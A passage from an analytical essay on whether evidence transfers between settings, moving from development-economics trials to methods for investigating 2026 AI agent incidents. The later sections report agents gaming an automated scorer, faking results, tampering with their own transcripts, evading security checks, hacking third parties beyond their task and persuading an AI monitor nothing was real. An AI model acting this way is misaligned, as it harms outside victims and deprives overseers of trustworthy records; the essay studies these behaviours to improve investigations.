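Bold and colleagues adjusted these figures because the ministry's schools happened to have better scores before the programme began. Without the adjustment, the gains are 0.15 and 0.12, and the gap between them could easily be chance. The adjustment is reasonable, since the researchers looked for signs that someone had interfered with the lottery and found none. Even so, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the adjusted one a little less than one time in ten, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. In Vivalt's data, too, programmes run by governments had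 smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for the number of people in each study.

The ministry and the charity found teachers for about the same share of schools, although the ministry's posts stayed vacant slightly longer. But the ministry paid its teachers later and visited them less often. Meanwhile, the government hired another 18,000 contract teachers across the country, who got permanent jobs in September 2011 after the national teachers' union demanded them. Bold and colleagues suggest that the ministry's teachers stopped believing that their jobs depended on how well they taught, though they present this explanation more tentatively than the test results. If this explanation is right, only the charity's teachers had a reason to take the contract's terms seriously, even though both groups had the same written contract.

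### What else has to be in place

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Jeremy Hardie use the term "support factor" for anything that must be present for a cause to have its effect. For example, striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen in the room. The Kenyan teachers' belief that they could lose their jobs was a support factor.

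A randomised trial can measure an effect without identifying any of its support factors, the other conditions the effect depends on. Random assignment spreads these evenly between the two groups, so the researcher doesn't need to know what they are. This is a great advantage during the trial, but it leaves anyone who wants to apply the result elsewhere without a list of conditions to check.

One of Cartwright and Hardie's examples is class size. A large trial in Tennessee in the 1980s found that young children learned more in smaller classes. California then very quickly cut class sizes across the state, but scores did not rise as they had in Tennessee. The Tennessee schools had enough qualified teachers and rooms, while California had to hire many teachers without full qualifications and turn other school space into classrooms.

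A programme can also fail because its planners described it wrongly. A nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu taught mothers how to feed their children better, and children's health improved. A similar project in Bangladesh had little effect. In many of the Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and the mother-in-law decided who ate what. A programme described as "teach whoever controls the food", rather than "teach the mothers", might have worked in both places.

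Allcott gives a medical example in which the support factor was skill. Two large trials in the 1990s found that surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck was fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. The trials had accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Death rates at other hospitals were significantly higher, and some of their patients might have done better on drugs.

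Missing support factors are much easier to name after a failure than before one. In *Using case studies to explore the external validity of 'complex' development interventions* (2013), the World Bank sociologist Michael Woolcock proposes three things to ask about when looking for them in advance.

The first is causal density, meaning how many decisions and interactions lie between the programme and its result. Woolcock judges this by asking how much face-to-face contact the work requires, how much discretion front-line staff have, how strongly others press them to do something else, and whether anyone already knows a solution. Adding iodine to salt has low causal density by all four criteria. A campaign to change people's health habits has much higher causal density, because staff have to deal with people one at a time and have no proven method to follow.

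Implementation capability is whether the organisation in the new place can do the job. Woolcock cites a test of postal services as evidence that nobody should take this for granted. Researchers sent ten letters to non-existent addresses in each of 159 countries, all of which had agreed to return such letters to the sender. Twenty-five countries returned none of them within 90 days.

Woolcock's third heading, reasoned expectations, is about how long a programme takes to work. Suppose two programmes show the same gain after three years, but one peaked in the first year and is fading, while the other had no effect for two years and has just begun to work. An evaluation at year three would rate them equally, and one at year one would have led to the better programme being closed. To use either result elsewhere, a planner needs some idea of how quickly the programme should work.

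For complex programmes, Woolcock would assume that a result does not carry over until somebody shows that it does. The Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, for example, made it easier for small firms to register, with reasonable success in the cities, and then extended the scheme to rural areas. Officials carried it out as planned, but registrations fell. Isolated villagers distrusted the state, and a campaign urging them to register made them more suspicious.

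Asking these questions would have shown that the programme was at risk in Kenya, where it relied on teachers' daily efforts and faced organised opposition. They are less useful for predicting the size of an effect. Opower only posted letters, and few programmes have lower causal density, yet its best site saved five times as much as its worst.

### Adjusting for a different population

Sometimes the main difference between two places is who lives there. In that case a researcher can calculate a new prediction, using a formula that the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim set out as part of a general theory of when causal findings carry over:

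P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

P stands for probabilities in the source and P* for probabilities in the target. The outcome is y, such as passing an exam, and the treatment is x, such as tutoring. do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, as a trial does, instead of observing who happened to get it. z is the group a person belongs to, and Σz means "add up over all the groups". The left side is the probability of the outcome in the target if everyone there received the treatment. To find it, the researcher multiplies each group's result from the source by that group's share of the target population and adds up the products.

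Suppose a tutoring trial finds that tutoring raises the pass rate by 10 percentage points in group A and by 2 points in group B. Group A makes up 80% of pupils in the source but only 20% in the target. Applying the formula once with tutoring and once without it gives these pass rates:

| | Without tutoring | With tutoring | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Group B | 70% | 72% | 2 points |
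| Source (80% A, 20% B) | 54% | 62.4% | 8.4 points |
| Target (20% A, 80% B) | 66% | 69.6% | 3.6 points |

The same effects follow from the last column, with 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 in the source and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 in the target. An official in the target who relied only on the trial's headline result would expect more than twice the benefit that tutoring should bring.

All of this assumes that members of the same group respond the same way in both places. In symbols, P(y|do(x), z) has to equal P*(y|do(x), z) for every group. Predicting only the effect, and not the pass rates themselves, requires a weaker assumption. Pupils in the target may start from a different pass rate, as long as tutoring adds the same number of points to it.

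If the assumption fails, the formula gives a precise but wrong answer. Suppose many group B pupils in the target miss the sessions because they have jobs after school, so tutoring does not raise the group's pass rate. The true effect is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 points, not 3.6. If tutoring also takes time from their homework and lowers their pass rate by 3 points, the overall effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4, and the programme does slight harm. The official could not have predicted either result from the source data. The trial also provides the least information about group B, which matters most for the prediction. Group B was only a fifth of the source, so an error of one point in its estimated effect changes the source average by 0.2 points but the prediction for the target by 0.8.

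### How the adjustment did in practice

Allcott tried this kind of adjustment on the Opower trials, which should have suited it because they had ten source sites around the country and detailed records on about 508,000 households. Allcott looked for household characteristics that affected the savings, such as electric heating, a swimming pool or a larger house, then adjusted for how common they were at the 101 later sites.

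The adjustment did not help. One method predicted an average saving of about 1.9% and another about 1.7%, when the true figure was 1.26%. The first prediction was less accurate than making no adjustment. Homes with electric heating had saved more at the early sites and were three times as common at the later ones, so that method raised its estimate when it should have lowered it. Sites with higher predicted savings did not tend to save more. Nationwide, errors of this size would overstate first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

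Part of the trouble was that some important features vary between sites but not between households within a site. A supplier's ownership is the same for all its customers, so comparing them with each other cannot show whether ownership matters. Pritchett and Sandefur (2013) make the same point about countries in *Context Matters for Size*. If an effect depends on how well a country's public schools work, comparing pupils within one country cannot reveal that dependence, however large the trial.

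Adjusting for site-level features such as ownership and local politics did better, but it explained just under a third of the decline between early and later sites. It was also unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and few programmes have that many trials. By Allcott's measure, 61 of the 101 later sites fell outside the range of the first ten on features such as size and ownership, and the formula cannot estimate effects for a group that never appeared in the source.

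It also requires good information about the target. Allcott had only averages for the later sites, and in poor countries a researcher may need a new survey to learn even that much. Vivalt is a little more encouraging, and reports that accounting for differences between studies can appreciably reduce the unexplained variation. In the 2019 figures, the best single explanatory variable removed about two-thirds of the variation in deworming's effect on weight, but almost none for several other outcomes. The deworming figure comes from nine studies, and with so few, the best of several candidate variables will often fit well by luck.

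### A strong study from elsewhere or a weak one from home

Officials often already have some local evidence that doesn't come from a trial. Pritchett and Sandefur imagine a Brooklyn school head looking for ideas. The US Department of Education's catalogue of proven programmes would direct her to a randomised trial in Boise, Idaho, and give less weight to careful but non-randomised research from places much more like Brooklyn.

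Both kinds of evidence can mislead her. The Boise result may be right about Boise and wrong about Brooklyn. The local study may be biased, for example because the families who chose a programme were more ambitious to begin with. Pritchett and Sandefur write the choice as a weighted average:

estimate for the target = α × (trial result from elsewhere) + (1 − α) × (local non-randomised result)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 means ignoring the local study, as strict rankings of evidence recommend, and setting it to 0 means ignoring the trial.

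Pritchett and Sandefur argue that people who set α to 1 are assuming, though they rarely defend it, that a programme's effect is constant across countries while the bias in non-randomised studies varies a great deal. Say a trial in one country finds a gain of 5 points, while non-randomised studies find 1 point in a second country and 9 in a third. If the true effect is 5 everywhere, the study in the second country must be 4 points too low and the one in the third 4 points too high. That could be true, but it would be odd to assume it without evidence, since the habits and institutions that shape who joins a programme probably also shape how it affects them.

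The better source then depends on which error is larger. If bias typically puts a local study off by 3 points, and true effects typically differ between places by 5, the local study is a safer guide than a trial from elsewhere. *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2015) compared the two errors for several policies, including small loans, migration and education. Local non-randomised evidence had a smaller mean squared error (the average of the squared errors, which gives large errors extra weight) than trials from elsewhere. Adding more trials narrowed the gap but did not necessarily reverse it.

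In the Opower data, by contrast, Allcott found that trial results from other sites predicted a site's savings better than non-randomised estimates from the site itself. The two findings are compatible. The letter's true effect usually differed between sites by less than half a percentage point, so using a result from another site added little error. The effect was also small, and household energy use changes for many other reasons, so before-and-after comparisons were badly off. The effects of schooling and migration policies probably vary much more between countries. Neither kind of evidence is better in general, so a reader has to estimate the likely error of each for the programme in question.

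The World Bank economist Berk Özler agreed with the basic message of Pritchett and Sandefur's paper, that people must learn to live without external validity, but found little else in it to get excited about. One practical suggestion in the paper deserves more attention. Researchers who run a trial can also work out what a non-randomised study would have found in the same place. The difference between the two results is the non-randomised study's bias, and knowing it helps people elsewhere judge how far to trust their own local studies. Pritchett and Sandefur also want many more trials, run by the organisations that will use the results.

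People who make these decisions seem to care about where a study was done at least as much as how it was done. In a 2025 paper, Vivalt, Aidan Coville and a co-author asked 156 officials and aid workers to choose between programmes backed by different kinds of evidence. On average, they would accept an estimated benefit 6.7 percentage points lower if the study came from their own country instead of another region, and 4.8 points lower if it was a randomised trial instead of an observational study. The difference between those two figures is within the margin of error. They would give up another 3.1 points for a local expert's recommendation.

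They may still misread whichever study they choose. In an earlier experiment with 400 people, Vivalt and Coville asked participants what effect they expected a programme to have, showed them real results and asked again. Researchers and officials alike changed their minds more readily for good news than for bad, and paid too little attention to how uncertain each result was. They were also too confident in their final estimates, giving ranges 31% narrower than the evidence justified.

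## What evidence does an incident analysis rest on, and can others reuse it?

Allcott could test whether the early Opower results held at later sites because he had access to the household records. Readers of an AI incident analysis seldom have similar access. The company whose model failed usually keeps the records, and readers get some counts, quotations and the investigators' conclusions. How much they can check depends on what kind of record supports each claim and how much of that record the investigators were able to publish.

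### What each kind of record can show

A transcript shows what an agent did, in what order, and what responses it received. Someone who has the transcripts can count the failures again, apply a stricter definition of failure, or look for something the first investigators didn't think of.

The chain of thought adds the agent's stated reasons. In the Hugging Face case, it showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, which a list of actions could not have shown. It is weaker evidence of why they joined, because models don't write down everything that influences them.

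An investigator can learn little about motives from logs of other people's systems, but the developer doesn't control those logs. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An outsider with both these logs and the developer's records could use one to look for gaps in the other.

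Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had put together the data it was giving Wijk's team. They could hardly have learned this from the data itself, but nobody else can repeat the interviews.

Press reports come out first and usually draw least on the records. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, The Decoder reported that the agents' goal had been to steal the test's solutions. A month later, Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. A company that secured its answer keys because of the early coverage would have protected the less important target.

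### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation is the best available example of what outsiders can do with good access, and the investigators are unusually open about what they lacked. Some gaps matter much more than others, depending on which conclusion a reader wants to use.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The investigation also left out three things METR had earlier said such an investigation should cover: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The report is therefore a good source on one week in July, but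 not on how the behaviour began or how common it is. Even some findings about that week may not hold for later dates. The investigators found no agent that had managed to rewrite its own earlier records by 13 July, but many had wanted to, and the investigation did not cover the days that followed.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and found that the set held only about 30% of the relevant activity.

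On their third visit, the investigators received about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. They ran the test again and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to an agent in the set. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity, after allowing for transcripts that had lost some content.

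The fuller set changed the investigators' account. They had thought a word that kept appearing on the board was the name of a project phase, but it was usually the name of an agent that had given others hundreds of assignments. They also discovered only on this visit that agents had tampered with some of the transcripts. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have missed both facts, and readers could not have noticed.

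At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained results that an agent had faked to fool the scorer, which the agents wrongly believed would read their transcripts to check for cheating. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but an earlier AI-run search for deception had missed them, and the later search may have missed subtler ones. Faked results make step-by-step accounts of what a particular agent did less reliable. They cast much less doubt on the finding that agents communicated on a huge scale, because the messages also survive in a separate copy of the board. The investigators looked for signs that agents had altered that copy and thought tampering was unlikely.

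Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that investigators should treat any suspect agent's transcripts as untrusted input and protect the systems that record them as carefully as any other critical security system. Rein, who works at METR, adds that today's models are still fairly bad at hiding what they do. Analyses of the 2026 incidents benefit from this, but it may not hold for later models.

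The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock, then tested the method on about 139,000 actions whose times they knew. The median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The estimates are good enough for a day-by-day history but less reliable for working out which agent had an idea first. At least three agents seem to have faked results before the one whose technique spread to other agents, and the investigators couldn't tell whether the others had ignored those three or whether some of the estimated times were wrong.

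### Letting AI agents read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the three investigators could not read them in six days. They gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators say the agents were often unreliable, and that a human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of their errors.

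Sol was an odd choice of reader because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running it. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often took on the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made their account too charitable. They never caught it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

Mistakes in an AI search matter most for claims that something didn't happen. The investigators report that agents rarely thought about hiding from people, and that a search for agents trying to warn a human found three to six that briefly considered it and none that did it. One overlooked transcript could disprove the claim that none did. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack also comes from an AI search, but only a large number of mistakes in the same direction would change it much. The investigators ran twelve such searches over the full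 set of transcripts and had little time to read the results of several, including one on how agents evaded security checks.

### What the investigators could not run or print

About 95% of the agents involved were running OpenAI's internal research model, which did most of the damage. The investigators could not query this model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, so resampling it was ruled out. The investigators' explanation, that impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, fits what the agents wrote, but nobody could test it by giving the same model a solvable task at the same point.

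OpenAI also redacted some of the context about how this model was trained and used, which may be the most serious gap for anyone applying the findings elsewhere. One OpenAI researcher remarked that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they cooperated so readily on the board, but investigating this was out of scope. If the remark is right, another developer's agents might find a similar board and make little use of it. Under Ruzzene's standard, a comparable case study reports the factors that mattered to the result, and here a likely factor is missing.

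The limits on quotation are less serious. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30. They paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. Readers can follow the argument but can't judge whether an agent sounded eager or reluctant in a paraphrased passage.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from the credits, but they write that they knew a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but their admission gives readers more reason to doubt the report's tone and emphasis than its numbers.

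### Anthropic's two searches

OpenAI's investigators studied one event in depth, while Anthropic had to find out how many events there were. Anthropic's July search covered only the hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January.

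Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

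The missing incident wasn't among the original 141,000 transcripts, so reading them more carefully would not have found it. The second search is far better evidence, and reassuringly it found all four known cases, but Anthropic already knew how to recognise those. The filter would probably have missed a harmful action that left no trace of internet access. The reviewer was also a Claude model, and Anthropic found in separate tests that Mythos 5's written reasoning had persuaded one type of AI monitor that nothing real was at stake. It is therefore much safer to conclude that at least four incidents happened than that there were no others.

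The same caution applies when a scan finds no problems. METR (2026) said in an August security update that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's first scan would have supported a similar statement about January.

### One transcript for everyone

Anthropic also published the transcript of the run that worried it most, in which Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and published a malicious software package. Outsiders can therefore study a complete run without asking permission, which they cannot do with the Hugging Face report.

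Some of Anthropic's claims are now easy to check. The company used an AI grader to sort the model's reasoning by whether it treated each new piece of evidence as real or simulated. By the grader's count, the model described what it saw as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question in 27%. Anyone can sort the same passages by hand and compare the results. This is worth doing because Anthropic advises more caution about absolute rates that come from a single AI grader.

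Other claims can't be checked from the text alone. Repeating the company's follow-up questions requires access to Mythos 5, and outsiders normally can't examine the model's internal activity. A single transcript also can't show how typical it is. The models in Anthropic's incidents behaved quite differently from one another. Opus 4.7, for instance, recognised that its target was a real company, while Mythos 5 kept insisting that the situation was a simulation. Someone who studied only the published run would learn a lot about one kind of failure but could easily mistake it for the usual kind.

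### More access for investigators, less for readers

After OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents, and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR thinks these researchers should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts or test environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest investigations, METR would also like developers to retrain models with parts of the training data removed, to see which parts matter.

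The Hugging Face investigators got the interviews and, eventually, nearly all the transcripts. They couldn't run the main model, and they weren't allowed to investigate the origins of the behaviour in training. Companies have allowed more access on other occasions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

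METR's agreement to investigate the four Anthropic incidents is closer to its proposals. The investigation runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information. The extendable timeline and wider transcript coverage address weaknesses of the OpenAI investigation, which was short and had a fixed window.

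Giving evaluators better access doesn't guarantee that readers will see more of the evidence. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's for its risk assessments. The following month, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, conceded in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

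In an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the power to veto publication and made no redactions.

Neither document is an incident analysis, and two examples are too few to generalize from. But the pattern is unsurprising, because the details that help an investigator most, such as how a model was trained, are often the ones a company least wants its competitors to read. METR partly addresses this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which conclusions they are taking on trust.

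### Public databases

Databases cover many incidents in little depth. Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, which groups reports about the same event, mostly news articles, under one number. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically.

Incident totals from different sources are hard to compare because the sources define "incident" differently. The AI Incident Database counts near misses such as AISI's as incidents, while the OECD puts them in a separate category, "hazards". If one source lists twice as many incidents as another, the difference may come entirely from near misses.

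Reliance on the press affects which incidents are recorded. A journalist has to hear about an event and think it worth a story, which favours incidents involving famous companies and victims who complain. METR's pilot study documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including by faking results and trying to cover their tracks. Much of this kind of behaviour happens inside companies, where no outsider can report it.

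Even a break-in at a real organisation can stay hidden. Anthropic's January incident was not made public for about eight months, until OpenAI's disclosure led the company to search its own files. A chart of incidents by publication date would therefore show a surge in the summer of 2026 partly because companies started looking then.

Researchers can still use a database to show that a type of failure exists, which Small accepts a single case can do, and to find cases to study closely. The proportions of different incidents in a database are much less trustworthy. If a third of the entries involved chatbots, that might only be because journalists use chatbots and so notice their failures. The entries also don't record how many times a system ran without trouble, so their counts can't be used as failure rates.

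### Official reporting forms

Mandatory reporting could correct some of this, since companies would have to report incidents even if no newspaper had noticed them. But the duty has to fall on the right organisation. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models, whereas AISI, which ran the tests in its own case, is a government institute.

The forms also cover different information. A report under SB 53 includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer's internal use of a model was involved. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to submit much more detailed reports, which cover the chain of events, the model involved, and a root-cause analysis, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed.

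Suppose a researcher wants to know whether agents misbehave more often when their task is impossible. A root-cause analysis under the EU code would probably mention that a task was impossible, but a short plain description under SB 53 or a news story might not. The researcher could compare the records only on what they all contain, such as the date, the company and the rough type of harm, which would not answer the question.

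Outsiders may never see the fuller reports. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated summaries each year. Companies may be franker in a confidential report, which is a reasonable argument for the exemption. But the owner of another system can't learn from an anonymised summary which model failed or what it had been asked to do.

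## Can the investigation methods be used on other systems?

A complete set of transcripts shows what an agent did, but an investigator has to run the model again to find out whether the agent would have stopped if it had known that its target was a real person. Other methods sort an incident's causes into standard categories. These methods are much easier to use on another system because they need only a written account of the incident, but experiments that rerun the model are better at exposing a wrong explanation.

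### Restarting a model from an edited summary

An agent that works for hours produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software around the model replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary, and the agent continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues used this step, called compaction, to investigate AISI's worst run. Agents routinely continue from summaries, so editing one is a fairly natural way to change what an agent knows.

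The team produced a summary of everything up to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project. The raw summary called real people "personas", so the team replaced such words with neutral ones. It then made as many as 16 further edits, such as adding a statement that the attack would affect real people and removing details that Mythos 5 had wrongly cited as signs of a simulation.

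Next, the team restarted the model from the edited summary and gave it up to 50 turns. Nothing it did reached the internet; whenever it used a tool, a second AI model wrote a plausible reply based on the original transcripts. In separate runs from the same summary, the team instead asked the model a direct question, such as whether the attack would harm a real person. The team ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to all 16, for a total of 225 runs on each of ten models. An AI grader counted a run as a continued attack if the model carried out, attempted or prepared one.

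The most useful method compares what a model did with what it answered. Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope after about four edits to the summary, but it still continued the attack in every run after all 16. Missing information can't explain the attack, because both results came from the same summary, although the question may have drawn the model's attention to something it would otherwise have overlooked. When the team added a section forbidding the attack, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs, so it was not simply ignoring the summary.

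The size of the gap between what a model says and what it does depends on the question asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether a real person would be harmed, six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked despite answering yes. When they asked only whether the project's maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three. Anyone who uses the method on another system should therefore ask in several ways before concluding that a model says one thing and does another.

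The edits would need rewriting for another model, because some address mistakes that Mythos 5 had made under questioning, and another model may make different ones. The team's catalogue of 15 bad arguments for believing that the maintainer was simulated would also need rewriting. Several concern features of this project, such as a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments per answer than any other model, but it had also supplied examples of 14 of the 15. A model that made different bad arguments could score well on this list.

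### Editing the transcript itself

Anthropic resampled from the transcripts of its own incidents without summarising them first. At two early points in the Mythos 5 run, it changed what the tools had returned to make the surroundings look more real or more fake, then sampled the next five turns. At the later point, the model remarked that its target might be real in about 88% of runs with the more realistic version, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. Only an outright statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of runs.

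Resampling can also show whether an event in a transcript was typical. In one transcript, Anthropic's internal research model recognised a real company's name and called off its attack. When the researchers replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. It might have stopped later in the others, but a reader couldn't have learned from the original transcript alone that backing off was so unusual.

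In the same experiment, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning. The model always stopped when the opening called the situation real and never stopped when it called the situation simulated. It stopped 14% of the time after a neutral opening, compared with 5.5% when the researchers inserted nothing. Some of that difference may be chance, but it suggests that inserting any words into a model's reasoning can change its behaviour, whatever they mean. An investigator who didn't test a neutral opening could mistake this for an effect of the message.

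Anthropic names two weaknesses of resampling. Edited text and simulated replies never reproduce the original conditions perfectly, and a model restarted midway through a transcript may misbehave partly because the transcript already shows it misbehaving. The second weakness gets worse when a different model continues the transcript. Anthropic replayed key moments from three incidents on nine models, each of which inherited choices it might never have made, and warns that these replays don't reliably show how a model would act from the start. AISI's restarts have the same problem, since every model began from a summary of an attack already under way.

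Simulated replications avoid this by starting a model afresh in a scenario that resembles the incident. AISI built 100 of them, and Anthropic built sets based on its own, AISI's and OpenAI's incidents. However, they require inventing a whole world and keeping it consistent. In Anthropic's version, an AI auditor simulates that world and also tries to draw out bad behaviour, so the measured rates of bad behaviour are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

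### Asking the model, and looking inside it

Follow-up questions are the simplest experiment. The investigator cuts a transcript short, inserts a question from a human and samples the answer. Anthropic found that the answers depended a good deal on the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question came with a promise that no operator would read the reply. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to attack its target. When asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none. The second question is close to a leading one, so it is hard to know which answer better reflects what guided the attack.

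One variation doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, without context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, while the model had clearly treated about 1% as real during the incident. Part of the difference is due to the copies having to answer a question that the original could ignore. But the original had described 72% of the results as part of a simulation, so the context must have changed how it read most of them. This test is one of the easiest to repeat on another model because it needs no edited history or invented tool replies.

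Anthropic also looked for mismatches between the model's words and its internal activity. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns that activity into a short written description. Another, the template lens, scores how closely the activity resembles the activity that normally comes before a given word. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the autoencoder's description contained signs that they were real.

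The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, however, and the lens gives only scores for single words. Some descriptions are ambiguous even if accurate. According to one, the model was building a justification for continuing, which could mean that it was deceiving itself or just writing an argument. Anthropic treats these results as weak support for the other evidence, which seems right.

AI graders classified the outputs in nearly all this work. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions. For the same reason, anyone reusing these methods should run both the unedited and edited transcripts and report the difference.

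### What the target has to supply

The experiments differ in what they need, and a team outside the developer will often be able to run only some of them.

| Method | What the target has to supply | What most often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | A transcript with the full chain of thought | The model leaves out what influenced it |
| Follow-up questions | A transcript and access to the model | The wording changes the answer |
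| Resampling a single turn | A transcript that can be edited, and access to the model | The model carries on with what it has inherited |
| Restarting for many turns | The same, plus believable tool replies | The model notices that the replies are fake |
| Simulated replication | Access to the model and a believable world | The model notices that the world is fake |
| Interpretability | Access to the model's internal activity | The output has more than one reading |

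Lack of access to the model rules out more of these six methods than any other limitation. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not use five of them because they could not run the model that did most of the damage.

A transcript can appear to include the agent's original reasoning when it doesn't, because some developers' systems replace the chain of thought with a summary written by another model. When Järviniemi and colleagues ran their restarts with summarised reasoning, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue the task. The team interprets these refusals as coming from the summarising model, not the agent. An investigator who had only the summaries could easily have reported them as the agent's.

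Reusing a method can also fail for technical reasons. AISI ran its 100 scenarios without compaction. Opus 4.8 reasons at greater length than the other models, and in 153 of its 200 runs it filled its context window before it reached the turn limit. It may have attacked less often partly because it ran out of context.

### When the model suspects a simulation

The methods failed most clearly on GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the main restart analysis and put its results in an appendix, because it suspected a simulation too often for them to be confident in those results. In their separate scenario test, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than 10% for every other model.

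Simulation awareness is a problem because it means harmful behaviour may have a harmless explanation. A model that attacks a person it has correctly identified as invented has hurt nobody, and may not be willing to hurt a real one. Evaluation awareness can instead hide harmful tendencies, since a model that suspects its behaviour is being tested may hold back. An investigator can't assume that the two effects cancel out, or that a model had no such suspicions because its chain of thought doesn't mention them. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the team asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers included testing alignment.

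Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has called its surroundings simulated. In the real incidents, models wrongly called their surroundings simulated. OpenAI has found such statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work is real. GPT-6 Astra's attacks broke the rules of its task even if its surroundings were simulated.

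Anthropic is more cautious. In its replications of the hacking tests, the newer Claude models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Some of the clues were probably obvious, such as messages from supposed humans that read as if an AI had written them.

AISI seems right that the behaviour matters, and Anthropic seems right to be cautious about reading much into its frequency. A model that attacks based on a guess about its surroundings will sometimes guess wrong, and the incidents show the consequences. But how often it guesses "simulation" in a test depends heavily on how good the test is. The gap between 89% and 0.76% suggests that GPT-6 Astra was mostly reacting to flaws in the simulation, though the two figures come from very different tasks.

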